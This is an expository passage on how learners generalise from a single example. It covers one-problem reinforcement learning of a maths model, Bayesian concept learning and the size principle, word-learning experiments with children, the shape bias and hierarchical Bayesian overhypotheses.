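Each of the 16 conjunctions that fit the dax gives a suitable reward of the form "an object of this kind is in the tray". The ambiguity about the concept therefore carries over to the reward, and a demonstration adds new possibilities, such as rewards for the position of the gripper. Doubling a reward or adding the same constant to the reward for every final state also gives a reward that fits, but these differences are harmless because they don't change the robot's best behaviour in the demonstrated scene or in a new one.

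Assumptions about the demonstrator can rule out some rewards. If every movement carries a small penalty, a demonstrator whose reward was otherwise always zero would have stayed still. And if the demonstrator reached past a round, blue object to get the dax, the blue object probably wouldn't have earned the same reward. This makes it an unlabelled negative example. But the inference fails if the demonstrator didn't notice the blue object or had no reason to save effort.

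Another common assumption is that people choose better-rewarded actions more often, but don't always choose the best. Suppose there are 100 courses of action, and the probability of each is proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. If every reward is zero, the demonstrated course has a probability of 1%. If it alone has a reward of 10, its probability is 99.6%. The learner can therefore reject the zero reward by choosing the reward that makes the demonstration most likely. But with no other restriction, it will choose one that favours this exact course of action over all the others, so it still won't know which variations are acceptable.

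### Training a language model on one mathematics problem

One result seems to show that reinforcement learning can get much more from a single example. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes training a small language model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on one mathematics problem. The model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score as after training on 1,209 problems.

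Another problem that worked almost as well asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. A program gave the model a reward of 1 if its final answer was 12.8 and 0 otherwise. The researchers had already written the rule for success, so the model didn't have to infer it from an example.

The model also learned from many failures. Each training step used 1,024 attempts at the same problem. Before training, about 6% of the model's answers were 12.8, so a typical first step would contain about 65 successes and 959 failures. Most of the failures were 12.7, which is the more accurate answer. The training method compares each attempt with the others in its group, so a failed attempt becomes less likely if others in the group succeeded. A learner with one dax and no other labels has no comparable failures to learn from.

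When every attempt in a group succeeds, the comparison gives no signal, just as it gives none for a classifier that always accepts the dax. Yet test scores kept rising after accuracy on the training problem approached 100%, which it did within 100 steps. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the *entropy loss*, an additional term in the training objective that encourages varied answers. The variety causes an occasional mistake, which restores the signal. Without this term, the model improved little after about step 150.

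Most of the improvement didn't depend on the reward being correct. The table gives the best MATH500 score the model reached in different versions of training on the sail problem.

| Training | Best MATH500 score |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| Reward for the answer 12.8 | 74.8% |
| Reward for the answer 12.7 | 73.4% |
| Reward for the wrong answer 4 | 57.0% |
| Reward for a number that the model never guessed | 64.4% |
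| No reward, only encouragement to vary its answers | 63.4% |

When the required answer was a number the model never guessed, the model got no reward, but its score still rose by 28 points. Much of this gain seems to come from fixing the format of its answers. The untrained model put only 60% of its MATH500 answers in the required box, and about 40% of its outputs ended in endless repetition. When Wang and colleagues rewarded any answer the program could read, right or wrong, the score rose by about 29 points. Rewarding the correct answer added about seven more, so format explains most of the increase but not all of it.

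Pretraining supplied most of the skill. The model could already do almost every step of the sail problem, and Wang and colleagues say that a single example provides almost no additional knowledge. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved only from 40.8% to 45.8% after training on the same problem. The Qwen model almost never earned a reward on two problems, one because the answer key was wrong and the other because the problem was too hard. Training on them raised its score by 18 and nine points respectively, compared with 28 or more for the other problems.

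*Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) later reported that even random rewards greatly improved Qwen2.5-Math models on MATH500 but often failed to help models from other families. Critics also suspected that Qwen's training data had included the test problems. In slides for a talk on the one-problem experiments, Wang accepts that this contamination happened but argues that it doesn't invalidate the result. He seems right about the narrow claim that training on one problem can match training on 1,209. Contamination is a more serious objection to the claim that the model learned to reason better, since some of the improvement could come from recalling solutions.

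*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one carefully chosen mathematics problem improves a model's results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that an artificial problem designed to combine several subjects works better still. A single problem can't contain all that science, so this also suggests that training mainly makes existing abilities easier to use. A model learning an arbitrary new category would have no such ability to draw on.

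### Taste aversion and the right kind of bias

Animals sometimes learn a useful rule from a single bad experience. A rat that becomes ill after eating something with an unfamiliar taste may avoid that taste from then on, even if the illness began hours later. Unlike the language model, the rat hasn't had a series of attempts with different outcomes, so its success needs another explanation.

*Relation of Cue to Consequence in Avoidance Learning* (John Garcia and Robert Koelling, 1966) describes an experiment in which rats drank flavoured water while each lick set off a flash of light and a click. Some of the rats then became ill, from radiation or a drug, and others received electric shocks. In later tests that presented the taste separately from the light and sound, the rats that had been ill avoided the taste but not the light and sound, while the shocked rats did the reverse.

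Both groups had experienced the same combination of cues, and either cue could have predicted the harm. Their experience fit more than one rule, so which rule they learned depended on their bias to connect illness with taste and pain with sights and sounds. This experiment used repeated pairings, but the same kind of bias explains how rats can learn from a single illness in other experiments. The bias rules out most possible causes before the rat has any evidence about a particular food.

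Evolution could have produced such a bias because food often causes illness and flashing lights rarely do. Experience helps too. Rats learn to avoid a new taste more easily than a familiar one, which they have often tasted without becoming ill. Those safe meals work much like negative examples.

The bias can still lead to a wrong rule. In the experiment, the rats learned to avoid the flavoured water, but the water was harmless and radiation or a drug had made them ill.

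## What the choice of example tells the learner

Someone who holds up an object and says "This is a dax" has usually chosen it because it is a dax. A learner who knows this can draw conclusions from the choice as well as from the label. These conclusions are weak after one example and become much stronger as similar examples accumulate. A wild rat learning which tastes to avoid can't draw them, because nobody chooses its food to teach it.

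### Prior, likelihood and averaging

In *Bayesian concept learning*, the learner gives every hypothesis a probability instead of settling on one. It judges a new object in four steps.

1. Before the example, each hypothesis h has a *prior* probability P(h), which reflects what the learner already expects concepts to be like.
2. The *likelihood* P(x | h) is the probability of getting the example x if h is the correct concept. It is zero if h doesn't include x.
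3. The learner multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to one. This gives the *posterior* probability P(h | x), its belief in h after the example.
4. The probability that a new object belongs is the sum of the posterior probabilities of all the hypotheses that include it.

The last step averages over hypotheses. Suppose the posterior is 40% for "round and red", 30% for "round" and 30% for "only this object". The large version of the dax then has a 70% chance of being a dax, although no rule has a majority.

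This method produced the similarity gradient for the 16 conjunctions, with equal priors and the same likelihood for every rule that fits the dax. Whether the likelihoods should be the same depends on how the learner came to see the example.

### Drawing from the world or from the concept

Suppose someone picks one of the 16 objects at random and then says whether it is a dax. Every hypothesis that includes our round, red, smooth, small object gives the same probability, 1/16, to getting this object with the label "dax". The example therefore eliminates the hypotheses that exclude the object and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. In *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning*, Tenenbaum calls this approach "weak Bayes" and considers it natural when the learner, or a random process, picks the objects and a teacher labels them.

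Now suppose the person picks at random from the daxes alone, an assumption that psychologists call *strong sampling*. This object had a one in four chance of being picked if "dax" means "round and red", but a one in 16 chance if everything is a dax. In general, the likelihood of one example is 1/|h|, where |h| is the number of objects in the concept, and the likelihood of n independent draws is 1/|h|^n. This is the *size principle*: smaller concepts that fit the examples make them more probable, and the advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

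The object and its label don't show how the person picked the object, so the learner has to know or guess. Someone who takes objects at random until one is a dax, and shows only that one, has in effect drawn it from the concept. A learner that chooses objects itself and asks about them, as Valiant's did, can't apply the size principle to the answers.

For the conjunctions, each attribute that a rule ignores doubles the number of objects the rule accepts, which halves the likelihood of any one example. With equal priors, we can consider each attribute separately.

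1. Requiring the dax's value has a weight of 1, and ignoring the attribute has a weight of 1/2.
2. The probability that the correct rule ignores the attribute is therefore (1/2)/(1 + 1/2), or 1/3.
3. An object that differs from the dax in k attributes belongs only if the rule ignores all k of them, which has a probability of 3^−k.
4. After three draws that all match the first dax, the weight for ignoring an attribute is 1/8 instead of 1/2, and the probability falls to 9^−k.

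| Attributes in which the object differs | Drawn from the world, any number of matching examples | Drawn from the concept, one example | Drawn from the concept, three matching examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 11% |
| 2 | 25% | 11% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 3.7% | 0.14% |
| 4 | 6.25% | 1.2% | 0.02% |

After one example, the size principle makes the learner more cautious but doesn't change how it ranks the objects. With these priors, each unseen object still has at most a 50% chance of belonging to the concept.

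Earlier, a learner that preferred simplicity multiplied a rule's weight by w for each attribute the rule mentioned. Using the size principle with n matching examples has the same effect as multiplying w by 2^n, so one example only doubles it. This can change a close decision. With w = 1/4, the learner used to accept everything except the dax's exact opposite, and now it accepts only the four nearest objects. But a learner that had little reason to choose w = 1/4 over w = 1/2 is still about as unsure as before.

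With more examples, the size principle largely solves the problem of never seeing a non-member. Suppose the second dax is round, red, rough and large. No further dax can refute "round", "red" or "everything", but each random draw makes them less probable. The probability of "round and red" rises from 64% after two daxes to 94% after five and 99.8% after ten.

These figures are reliable only if the sampling assumption is true. If "dax" means "round" and someone takes all ten examples from a box of red objects, the learner will be just as confident in the wrong meaning, "round and red".

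The size principle also can't replace a restricted hypothesis space. As Xu and Tenenbaum point out in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, if every grouping of objects were equally probable in advance, the best hypothesis would always contain only the examples. Averaging over all 32,768 concepts that fit the dax doesn't help, because it gives each of the other 15 objects the same probability of belonging to the concept, about 47%.

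### The number game and the healthy levels

Tenenbaum tested this account with the number game in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*. Eight people saw one or four numbers that fit an unknown rule and rated the probability that each of 30 other numbers also fit it. He told them the examples were random.

After seeing a single number, people gave most test numbers fairly similar ratings, with slightly higher ones for numbers that resembled the example. Given 16, they rated 8 above 9 and 17 above 87. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated powers of two near 100% and everything else near zero. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, which fit no simple rule, their ratings fell gradually with distance and dropped below 50% about two or three numbers beyond the examples.

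Tenenbaum's model has 5,083 hypotheses, of which 5,050 are intervals such as "between 10 and 20" and the rest are properties such as "even". The size principle explains the sharp rule. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 but only six powers of two, counting from 2. One random example therefore favours "powers of two" over "even" by about eight to one, and four examples favour it by about 4,800 to one. When 16 is the only example, many small hypotheses remain plausible, including short intervals, so averaging over them gives a gradual decline instead.

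He compared the full model with two simpler ones. R² is the share of the variation in people's ratings that a model accounts for.

| Model | Uses the size principle | Averages over hypotheses | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian model | Yes | Yes | 0.91 |
| Equal likelihood for every hypothesis that fits | No | Yes | 0.74 |
| Smallest hypothesis that fits | Yes | No | 0.47 |

The model without the size principle fit people's answers well after one example but not after four, when people's answers became sharper and the model's didn't. The evidence for the size principle therefore comes from the four-example trials, since people's answers to a single number fit either sampling assumption. Choosing the smallest hypothesis worked when four numbers shared a simple rule, but it was too conservative after one number.

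Eight people is a small group, and Tenenbaum set two of the model's parameters freely. He also had to decide which hypotheses people might consider, although he based the two main types on earlier studies of how people judge the similarity of numbers.

His other paper reports a related experiment with measurements instead of numbers and rules. Six people saw dots on a screen, each standing for a healthy person's levels of insulin and cholesterol, and drew the rectangle they thought covered all healthy levels. They left a wider margin around the dots when the dots were more spread out, and a narrower one when there were more dots. The Bayesian model predicts both patterns. Weak Bayes predicts the same margin every time, and a model that always chooses the smallest rectangle containing the dots predicts no margin.

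People always saw at least two dots. A single dot has no spread, so they would have had to rely entirely on their expectations about how wide healthy ranges tend to be.

### Dalmatians, dogs and animals

Xu and Tenenbaum tested the same idea with words. Suppose someone shows you three random examples of a "fep", and all three are Dalmatians. If "fep" meant "dog", that would be unlikely. Xu and Tenenbaum call this a *suspicious coincidence* and predicted that people would interpret the word more narrowly after seeing three Dalmatians than after seeing one.

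Suppose there are 20 times as many dogs as Dalmatians, and the learner initially thinks "dog" is 50 times as probable a meaning as "Dalmatian". After one Dalmatian, "dog" is still 2.5 times as probable, but after three, "Dalmatian" is 160 times as probable as "dog".

In the first experiment, 22 adults saw one or three examples and picked out the other feps from 24 pictures. In the second, 36 children aged three and four did the same with toys. Many of the children picked only a few toys, so in the third experiment the researchers asked another 36 children about ten toys one at a time. The examples came from animals, vegetables and vehicles, and the table gives average results for all three.

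| Participants | Examples | Same narrow kind (such as Dalmatians) | Other members of the everyday kind (such as dogs) | Other members of the broad kind (such as animals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | One | 96% | 76% | 9% |
| Adults | Three of the same narrow kind | 95% | 16% | 1% |
| Children, picking toys | One | 85% | 31% | 3% |
| Children, picking toys | Three of the same narrow kind | 83% | 13% | 3% |
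| Children, answering yes or no | One | 96% | 40% | 17% |
| Children, answering yes or no | Three of the same narrow kind | 94% | 6% | 0% |

The third experiment also tested whether repeating a word was enough to make children interpret it narrowly. In the one-example condition, the experimenter picked up the same toy three times and named it each time. In the other condition, she named three different toys once each. Children heard the word three times in both conditions, but they interpreted it narrowly only after seeing three different toys. This fits the sampling account, because showing the same toy again isn't a new draw from the category.

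When the three examples were different kinds of dog, adults accepted 91% of the other dogs and hardly any other animals. When they were different kinds of animal, adults accepted 87% of the animals that weren't the same everyday kind as the first example. Positive examples were therefore enough to teach words at all three levels of generality.

The model's predictions depend heavily on its prior. Its only candidate meanings are categories in a tree, which Xu and Tenenbaum built from adults' ratings of how similar the objects were. To match the adults' answers closely, they also had to multiply the prior probability of everyday categories such as "dog" by ten. This raised the correlation with the adults' answers from 0.89 to 0.99 but did not improve the fit to the children's. So the adults' tendency to extend a word from one Dalmatian to most dogs came largely from what they expected words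 to mean.

Extra information can make a single example much more useful. If the speaker adds that feps are a kind of dog, or that a nearby Labrador isn't a fep, the learner can rule out "dog" and all broader meanings. One Dalmatian may then be enough to suggest the narrow meaning.

Xu and Tenenbaum also describe a more direct test of the sampling assumption. In one condition, the experimenter chose and named three similar objects. In the other, she named the first object, and the child had to point to two more to win a sticker. These children chose objects that looked like the first, and the experimenter confirmed that they were right. Both groups saw nearly the same three examples, but the children, like the adults tested, interpreted the word narrowly only when the experimenter had chosen all three.

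The toy calculation predicts this. If the experimenter draws only the first dax and the learner chooses the other two, the size principle applies once. After three matching examples, the probability for an object that differs in k attributes is still 3^−k, compared with 9^−k when the experimenter draws all three.

### Does the suspicious coincidence hold up?

Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Words in Space and Time*, suspected that people narrowed the word's meaning because they could compare the three examples side by side. Seeing three green peppers together makes small shared details easier to notice. In everyday life, people usually encounter examples of a word at different times and places.

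They repeated the task with 58 adults across three experiments. When three examples appeared on the screen together, people accepted 11% of the other members of the everyday kind, compared with 48% after one example. When the examples appeared one after another for a second each, the effect reversed, and people accepted 53% after three examples and 31% after one. People accepted 52% after six examples in succession, although the size principle predicts that six should make people more cautious than three.

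Lewis and Frank (2018) replied in *Still Suspicious* with 12 online experiments of 50 people each. They varied whether the examples appeared together and three other details that differed between the earlier studies. They reproduced both Xu and Tenenbaum's effect and Spencer and colleagues' reversal, but found that the order of the trials explained most of the difference.

In all six experiments where the single examples came first, people interpreted the word more narrowly after three examples than after one. The difference was large, between 1.1 and 1.4 standard deviations, and it was just as large when the examples appeared one after another. In the six experiments where the three examples came first, the difference was close to zero or slightly reversed. Lewis and Frank's explanation is that people who had already seen three green peppers took them into account when they later saw one.

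This is convincing evidence that people don't need to see the examples together. But trial order can't explain all of Spencer and colleagues' results. In their second experiment, the three-example trials came first, so no earlier examples could have affected them, yet people accepted 53% of the other members. In two supplementary experiments with the same order but with the examples shown together, people accepted 17% and 11%. Lewis and Frank also found signs that timing mattered when the three-example trials came first.

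The simplest Bayesian model has trouble explaining effects of trial order. *Word learning as category formation* points out that the likelihood of a set of independent examples doesn't depend on the order in which the learner sees them. A fuller model could reasonably treat the whole experiment as communication, in which people try to work out why the experimenter is showing them one pepper after showing them three, but this would make the theory harder to refute. *Word learning as category formation* also argues that other theories can explain the suspicious coincidence effect, so the effect alone doesn't establish that people make Bayesian inferences.

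*Non-Bayesian Noun Generalization in 3- to 5-Year-Old Children* (Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues, 2015) tested the model's prediction that, as children learn more about categories, they should interpret a word more narrowly after several similar examples. The reasoning is that a child who doesn't yet distinguish Labradors from other dogs can't find it suspicious that every dog called a "fep" is a Labrador. In two experiments, however, the children who knew more interpreted the word more broadly than both less knowledgeable children and adults.

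Basing the model's categories on children's own similarity judgements didn't fix this. Jenkins and colleagues suggest that combining Bayesian inference with knowledge of how words are formed could explain the result. This explanation would keep the size principle but change the prior.

The model considers only 12 hypotheses, although its 15 animal toys can be grouped in more than 30,000 ways. It gives a terrier a 71% chance of being a fep after one Labrador example and a 12% chance after three. Critics and defenders disagree mainly about the 12% figure. The 71% figure depends much more on the choice of those 12 hypotheses and their priors.

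### A teacher who picks a helpful example

Treating a speaker's example as a random draw assumes little about the speaker. Someone who wants to be understood may instead choose the example that best conveys the concept. Suppose the learner thinks "dax" means either "round" or "round and red", with equal probability. A helpful teacher who means "round" has a reason to hold up a round blue object, since it rules out "round and red".

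The learner can use this reasoning when the teacher holds up a red one.

1. With random draws, each red object has a probability of 1/8 under "round" and 1/4 under "round and red". A red example therefore gives "round" a posterior probability of 1/3, and a blue one makes it certain.
2. Suppose a teacher picks each object with a probability proportional to the belief it would give such a learner in the correct meaning. For "round", the four blue objects have a weight of 1 and the four red ones have a weight of 1/3, so the probability of any particular red object is 1/16.
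3. A teacher who means "round and red" can use only the four red objects, each with a probability of 1/4.
4. A learner who expects this kind of teacher therefore favours "round and red" by four to one, compared with two to one for random draws.

If the teacher expects the learner to reason this way, the odds rise to six to one, then eight to one, and so on. A teacher who always picks the most informative object would never show a red object to teach "round", so a single red dax would settle the question.

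But a helpful teacher has no such advantage when any of the conjunctions could be correct. Each of the four daxes fits 16 rules and gives "round and red" the same posterior probability of about 5%. The teacher therefore has no reason to prefer one dax to another, and the learner can only apply the size principle as if the dax had been drawn at random. With two examples, the teacher can do much better by choosing daxes that differ in every attribute that doesn't matter. A learner who knows that the teacher does this can identify any conjunction from what the two daxes have in common.

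People seem to treat an unusual example as informative. Four- and five-year-olds and adults tend to interpret a word more narrowly when its example is an atypical member of a category. A speaker who wanted to teach a word for birds in general would have little reason to choose a penguin as the example.

These inferences can also go badly wrong. A parent who points at a Dalmatian in the park may be pointing at the only dog there. A learner who assumes the parent chose it from all the dogs in the world will take its breed as evidence about the word's meaning, and one who assumes the parent chose it to be helpful may draw an even stronger conclusion.

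### Muggleton's bound for a single example

The size principle also led to a mathematical guarantee for learning from one example. In *Hypothesizing an algorithm from one example*, Muggleton (2023) assumes that a teacher draws a concept from a known prior and then draws an example at random from its members. The learner chooses the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. A concept's *generality*, g, is its share of the domain, weighted by how often each object occurs. Generality replaces |h| in the size principle, so the method can handle concepts with infinitely many members.

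With m examples, the learner chooses the hypothesis that minimises

−ln P(h) + m ln g(h).

The first term favours hypotheses with a high prior probability, such as short programs, and the second favours narrow ones. As the number of examples grows, the second term matters more.

Muggleton's bound concerns classification error, with objects again weighted by how often they occur. His earlier work gave a bound for concepts that cover at most half the domain, but for one example it allowed an error of up to 2.33, which guarantees nothing. His new version assumes that concepts cover at most a share α of the domain and gives

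expected error ≤ α(4.66 + 4 ln m)/m.

With one example, m is 1 and ln m is zero, so the expected error is at most 4.66 times the concept's share of the domain. For a concept that covers 1% of the domain, this bound is less than 5%. For "round and red", which covers 25% of the toy world, it is 117%. Error can't exceed 100%, so the bound gives no information for any concept that covers more than about 21% of the domain.

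But a learner that accepts only the example also has a low error on rare concepts, because its only mistakes are the members it misses. Its error is therefore at most g, which is less than a quarter of Muggleton's bound. If a concept covers 1% of the domain, the learner is at least 99% accurate even though it recognises no new members.

A learner can therefore have a low error without having learned the concept. The bound would even allow a learner to miss nearly every member and accept more than three times as many non-members as there are members. To show that a learner has learned a rare concept, a guarantee would also have to cover the share of members the learner recognises, as balanced accuracy does.

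Muggleton concludes that high accuracy from one example is possible "if and only if" the concept has low generality, but an upper bound can support only the "if". The "only if" fails for the earlier learner, which knew that every word names one combination of shape and colour. That learner identified the concept exactly from one dax, even though the concept covers a quarter of the domain.

The same problem affects some of the accuracy figures in his experiments with a program-learning system. In one, Muggleton gave the system the string "abcdefcdefgh", and it produced a rule for strings that start with "ab", repeat "cdef" any number of times and end with "gh". The rule's generality was one in 1,080, and he gives an expected accuracy of more than 99.57%, which is 100% minus 4.66/1,080. If the correct concept has the same generality, a program that accepts only the original string would be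 more than 99.9% accurate. The rule is better evidence of learning, because it also accepts strings with three or more repetitions, although the system's only example had two.

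## The biases people bring to a single example

Muggleton's bound assumes that the learner knows how likely each concept is before seeing an example. Nobody gives a child this information, yet a three-year-old who hears a new word for one object usually extends it to other objects in a predictable way. Psychologists have studied which generalizations people prefer after one example, and whether these preferences are learned or innate.

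### Hearing "chromium" once

Carey and Bartlett (1978), in *Acquiring a Single New Word*, tested how much three-year-olds learn from hearing a new word once. A nursery school teacher pointed out two trays, one red and one olive green, and asked the child to bring the chromium one, adding, "Not the red one, the chromium one." (Later accounts often make the other tray blue.)

The child therefore also got a negative example, the red tray, and the contrast with "red" suggested that "chromium" was a colour word. In the toy world, a teacher could ask for "the dax one, not the blue one" when two objects differ only in colour. The blue object rules out the eight conjunctions that ignore colour, and the wording suggests that the other attributes don't matter.

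Seven to ten days later, another adult showed the children nine colours and asked for the chromium one. Eight of the 19 children picked olive, but so did six of 20 children who had never heard the word. The difference is too small to be good evidence of learning, and olive may have looked like the odd one out. Other tests gave somewhat better evidence. Of the eight children who could reliably tell colour words from other words, four said that chromium was a colour and that "tearval", an invented word they had never heard, was not. One child called the olive colour something like "crum".

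Carey named this quick, partial learning *fast mapping*, and the slower process that completes it *extended mapping*. After two more exposures about ten weeks later, eight of the 19 children still showed no sign of having learned anything, two treated "chromium" as another word for green, and only one had fully learned the word.

Children who knew at least nine colour words did no better than those who knew four or fewer. But Carey and Bartlett also describe a study in which children who knew no colour words needed an average of 85 trials just to learn to say "red" when asked the colour of red objects. One exposure seems to help only children who already know that colours have names.

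### How long the word lasts

A child who chooses the right object for a new name may not remember the name. Horst and Samuelson (2008), in *Fast mapping but poor retention by 24-month-old infants*, showed two-year-olds two familiar objects and one new one. Kucker and Samuelson (2010), in *Object and Word Familiarization Differentially Boost Retention in Fast-Mapping*, report that the children chose the new object 69% of the time when they heard a new name, about twice the rate expected by chance. Five minutes later, when they had to pick it out from three equally new objects, they did no better than chance. They remembered some names if the experimenter had also named the object directly.

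Kucker and Samuelson found that a little experience with the objects made a large difference. When children had played briefly with the new objects beforehand, ten of the 13 who chose correctly at first could still find the right one five minutes later. Only six of 18 could if they had heard the new words beforehand instead, and eight of 18 if they had no preparation. Guessing would be right one time in three.

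Older children can remember a word for much longer. Spiegel and Halberda (2011), in *Rapid fast mapping abilities in 2 year olds*, cite a 1997 experiment by Lori Markson and Paul Bloom in which three- and four-year-olds remembered a new word for a month. Their test was easier, because only one of the objects had been named.

These retention tests measure whether a child remembers which object a word went with. They don't show how far the child would extend the word, because a child who fetches the right toy might still think the word applies to that toy alone.

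### Three assumptions about new words

A child who remembers a word perfectly still has to work out what it means. Ellen Markman and other psychologists proposed that children narrow the possibilities with assumptions like these:

- The *whole-object assumption*: a new word names the whole object, not a part of it or its colour.
- The *taxonomic assumption*: the word also covers other things of the same kind, not things that merely go together with the object.
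- *Mutual exclusivity*: each object has only one name, so a new word probably names something that doesn't have a name yet.

The whole-object assumption leads a learner to rule out Quine's rabbit parts, although the speaker could still have meant them. Markman and Jean Hutchinson tested the taxonomic assumption in 1984. A young child may match a cow with milk because the two go together, but is more likely to choose another animal if an adult gives the cow a new name and asks for another thing with that name. The child still has to work out how broad the kind is, such as whether a word means only Dalmatians or all dogs.

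Mutual exclusivity, the assumption that each object has only one name, can give the learner negative examples. Suppose a child already calls the round, blue, smooth, small object a "wug". Under this assumption, that object isn't a dax, which eliminates all eight conjunctions that ignore colour. A child who knows many names therefore has many negative examples, although nobody labelled them as such.

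The assumption that each object has only one name is often false, because one animal can be a Dalmatian, a dog and a pet. A child who never made exceptions couldn't learn the word "animal" for anything they already called a dog. Children also don't make this assumption when they first start learning words. *The development of a word learning strategy* (Halberda, 2003) found that 17-month-olds connected a new name with a new object, but 14-month-olds did not.

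### The shape bias

Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones showed in 1988 that young children treat some of an object's attributes as much more important than others. Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You're A Dog* describes the procedure. A researcher put a small, blue, U-shaped wooden toy in front of a three-year-old and said, "This is a dax." The researcher then brought out seven other toys, including larger and smaller copies, copies made of cloth or sponge, and toys that matched the original in size and texture but not in shape.

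The children extended the word to toys of the same shape despite large differences in size and material, a preference called the *shape bias*. If they had weighted all attributes equally, they would have had no reason to prefer a sponge copy of the toy to a wooden object of another shape.

The feature children use to extend a new word depends on the kind of word. *Perception, ontology, and word meaning* (Soja, Carey and Spelke, 1992) summarises experiments by Landau, Smith and Jones in which three-year-olds extended a noun for an object by shape, but an adjective by colour or texture. A child can therefore learn different rules from the same object, depending on whether they hear "This is a dax" or "This is a dax one".

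The feature children use to extend a name also depends on the kind of thing being named, so they don't always go by shape. Young children tend to extend names for substances, such as a paste or a gel, by material instead. For artefacts, what the object does can matter more than its shape, particularly if a demonstration shows why the object has the parts it does.

### Teaching children to prefer shape

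Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002) tested whether learning names can produce the shape bias in *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*. They taught eight 17-month-olds four made-up names, such as "zup", in weekly play sessions over seven weeks. Each name went with two objects that had the same shape but differed in size, colour and texture. In each session, the experimenter also showed an object of a different shape and said, for example, that it was not a zup. This object matched one zup in colour and the other in texture, so it helped to rule out both attributes as the basis for the name.

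In the final test, the experimenter named an unfamiliar object with a new word and asked for another one. The child chose from three objects, one matching in shape, one in colour and one in texture. The trained children chose the object with the same shape 70% of the time. Eight untrained children chose it 34% of the time, close to the 33% expected by chance.

A second experiment had three groups of eight children. One group received the same training, another learned names for categories organized by colour or texture, and the third played with the shape categories without hearing any names.

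| Training | Extended a trained category by the right attribute | Extended a new name by shape |
|---|---|---|
| Named shape categories, first experiment | 88% | 70% |
| No training, first experiment | 36% (by shape) | 34% |
| Named shape categories, second experiment | 66% | 65% |
| Named colour and texture categories | 67% | 34% |
| Shape categories without names | 62% | 32% |

All the trained groups learned something about the categories they had met, but only the children who learned names for shape categories extended new names by shape. These children had acquired a bias they could use with a single new example. The groups were small, but two experiments gave similar results, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

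The training also seemed to help at home. Over eight weeks in the first experiment, parents reported that the trained children had learned 41 new object names on average, while the untrained children had learned 14. The groups didn't differ in how many other words they learned. The second experiment makes it less likely that the gains came entirely from parents naming more objects at home. Parents whose children learned colour and texture categories had heard just as much naming, but their children didn't make the same gains.

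The choice among three objects measures which attribute the child considers most important, but not where the child thinks the category ends. A child who chose the object with the same shape might also have accepted the other two, or might have rejected all three if given the option.

### Bags of marbles

The trained children had learned something about object names in general. *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) uses Goodman's term *overhypothesis* for this kind of knowledge. An overhypothesis is learned or innate knowledge about what concepts of a given kind tend to be like.

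In Goodman's example, you empty several bags of marbles from a stack and find that some contain only black marbles and others only white ones. You then draw one black marble from another bag in the stack. You can reasonably conclude that the rest of that bag is black too, because you have learned that each bag contains a single colour. If the earlier bags had all been mixed, you could infer little about the others from one black marble.

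Kemp and colleagues' model learns about individual bags and about the whole stack at the same time. It uses β for the average share of black marbles across the stack and α for how mixed each bag tends to be. A small α means that most bags are nearly uniform. After one black marble from a new bag, the expected share of black marbles in that bag is

(1 + αβ)/(1 + α).

If β is one half, this is 99% when α is 0.02, 75% when α is 1, and 55% when α is 10. The learner has seen the same marble in each case, so the percentages differ only because of what it knows about other bags.

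In a 1983 study by Richard Nisbett and colleagues, participants imagined meeting one member of an unfamiliar island tribe, a brown, obese man. They concluded that most of the tribe was brown but estimated that a much smaller share was obese. Many explained that members of a tribe tend to have the same skin colour but differ in weight. Kemp and colleagues reproduced this pattern by giving their model data on 20 other tribes.

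The model also predicts which experiences best teach an overhypothesis. Suppose a learner can draw 64 marbles from bags that each contain marbles of a single colour.

- Taking 32 marbles from each of two bags shows what those bags contain, but says little about bags in general.
- Taking two from each of 32 bags gives strong evidence that bags are uniform, because every pair matches.
- Taking one from each of 64 bags gives no evidence about uniformity, because the learner never compares two marbles from the same bag.

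A learner who has seen only one member of each category cannot use those examples to learn which attributes members of a category share. Smith and colleagues gave each child two objects per category, which the model predicts is the most efficient number when the total number of objects is fixed.

The learner also needs to apply the overhypothesis to values it hasn't seen. If the first marble from a new bag is green, a learner who believes that each bag has one colour can predict more green marbles, but one who believes that each bag is all black or all white can't make a useful prediction. A child likewise has to extend a new name to objects of the same shape, even if no earlier name went with that shape. To make this possible, Kemp and colleagues gave the model ten possible shapes, more than appeared in its training data.

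### What a learned prior does for the dax

The earlier calculations usually gave each attribute of the dax an equal chance of mattering, but past experience can change those chances. Among the conjunctions that fit the dax, let r be the prior probability that the correct rule requires the dax's value of a particular attribute. The rule ignores that attribute with probability 1 − r.

1. If someone draws the dax at random from the concept, the size principle halves the weight of a rule that ignores the attribute.
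2. The weight for ignoring the attribute is therefore (1 − r)/2, and the weight for requiring it is r.
3. Dividing the first weight by the sum of the two gives the probability that the attribute is irrelevant, which is (1 − r)/(1 + r).

With r = 0.5, this is one third, as before. Suppose instead that r is 0.95 for shape and 0.05 for each of the other attributes.

| How the new object differs from the dax | Probability of being a dax, r = 0.5 throughout | Probability of being a dax, with a shape bias |
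|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 33% | 90% |
| Colour, texture and size | 3.7% | 74% |
| Shape only | 33% | 2.6% |
| All four attributes | 1.2% | 1.9% |

A learner that accepts any object with more than a 50% probability of being a dax accepts no new objects if its priors are equal, but accepts all eight round objects if it has the shape bias. The example alone couldn't determine which objects to accept, so this difference comes from the learned prior. But if "dax" means "round and red", the learner with the shape bias is confidently wrong about the four round, blue objects.

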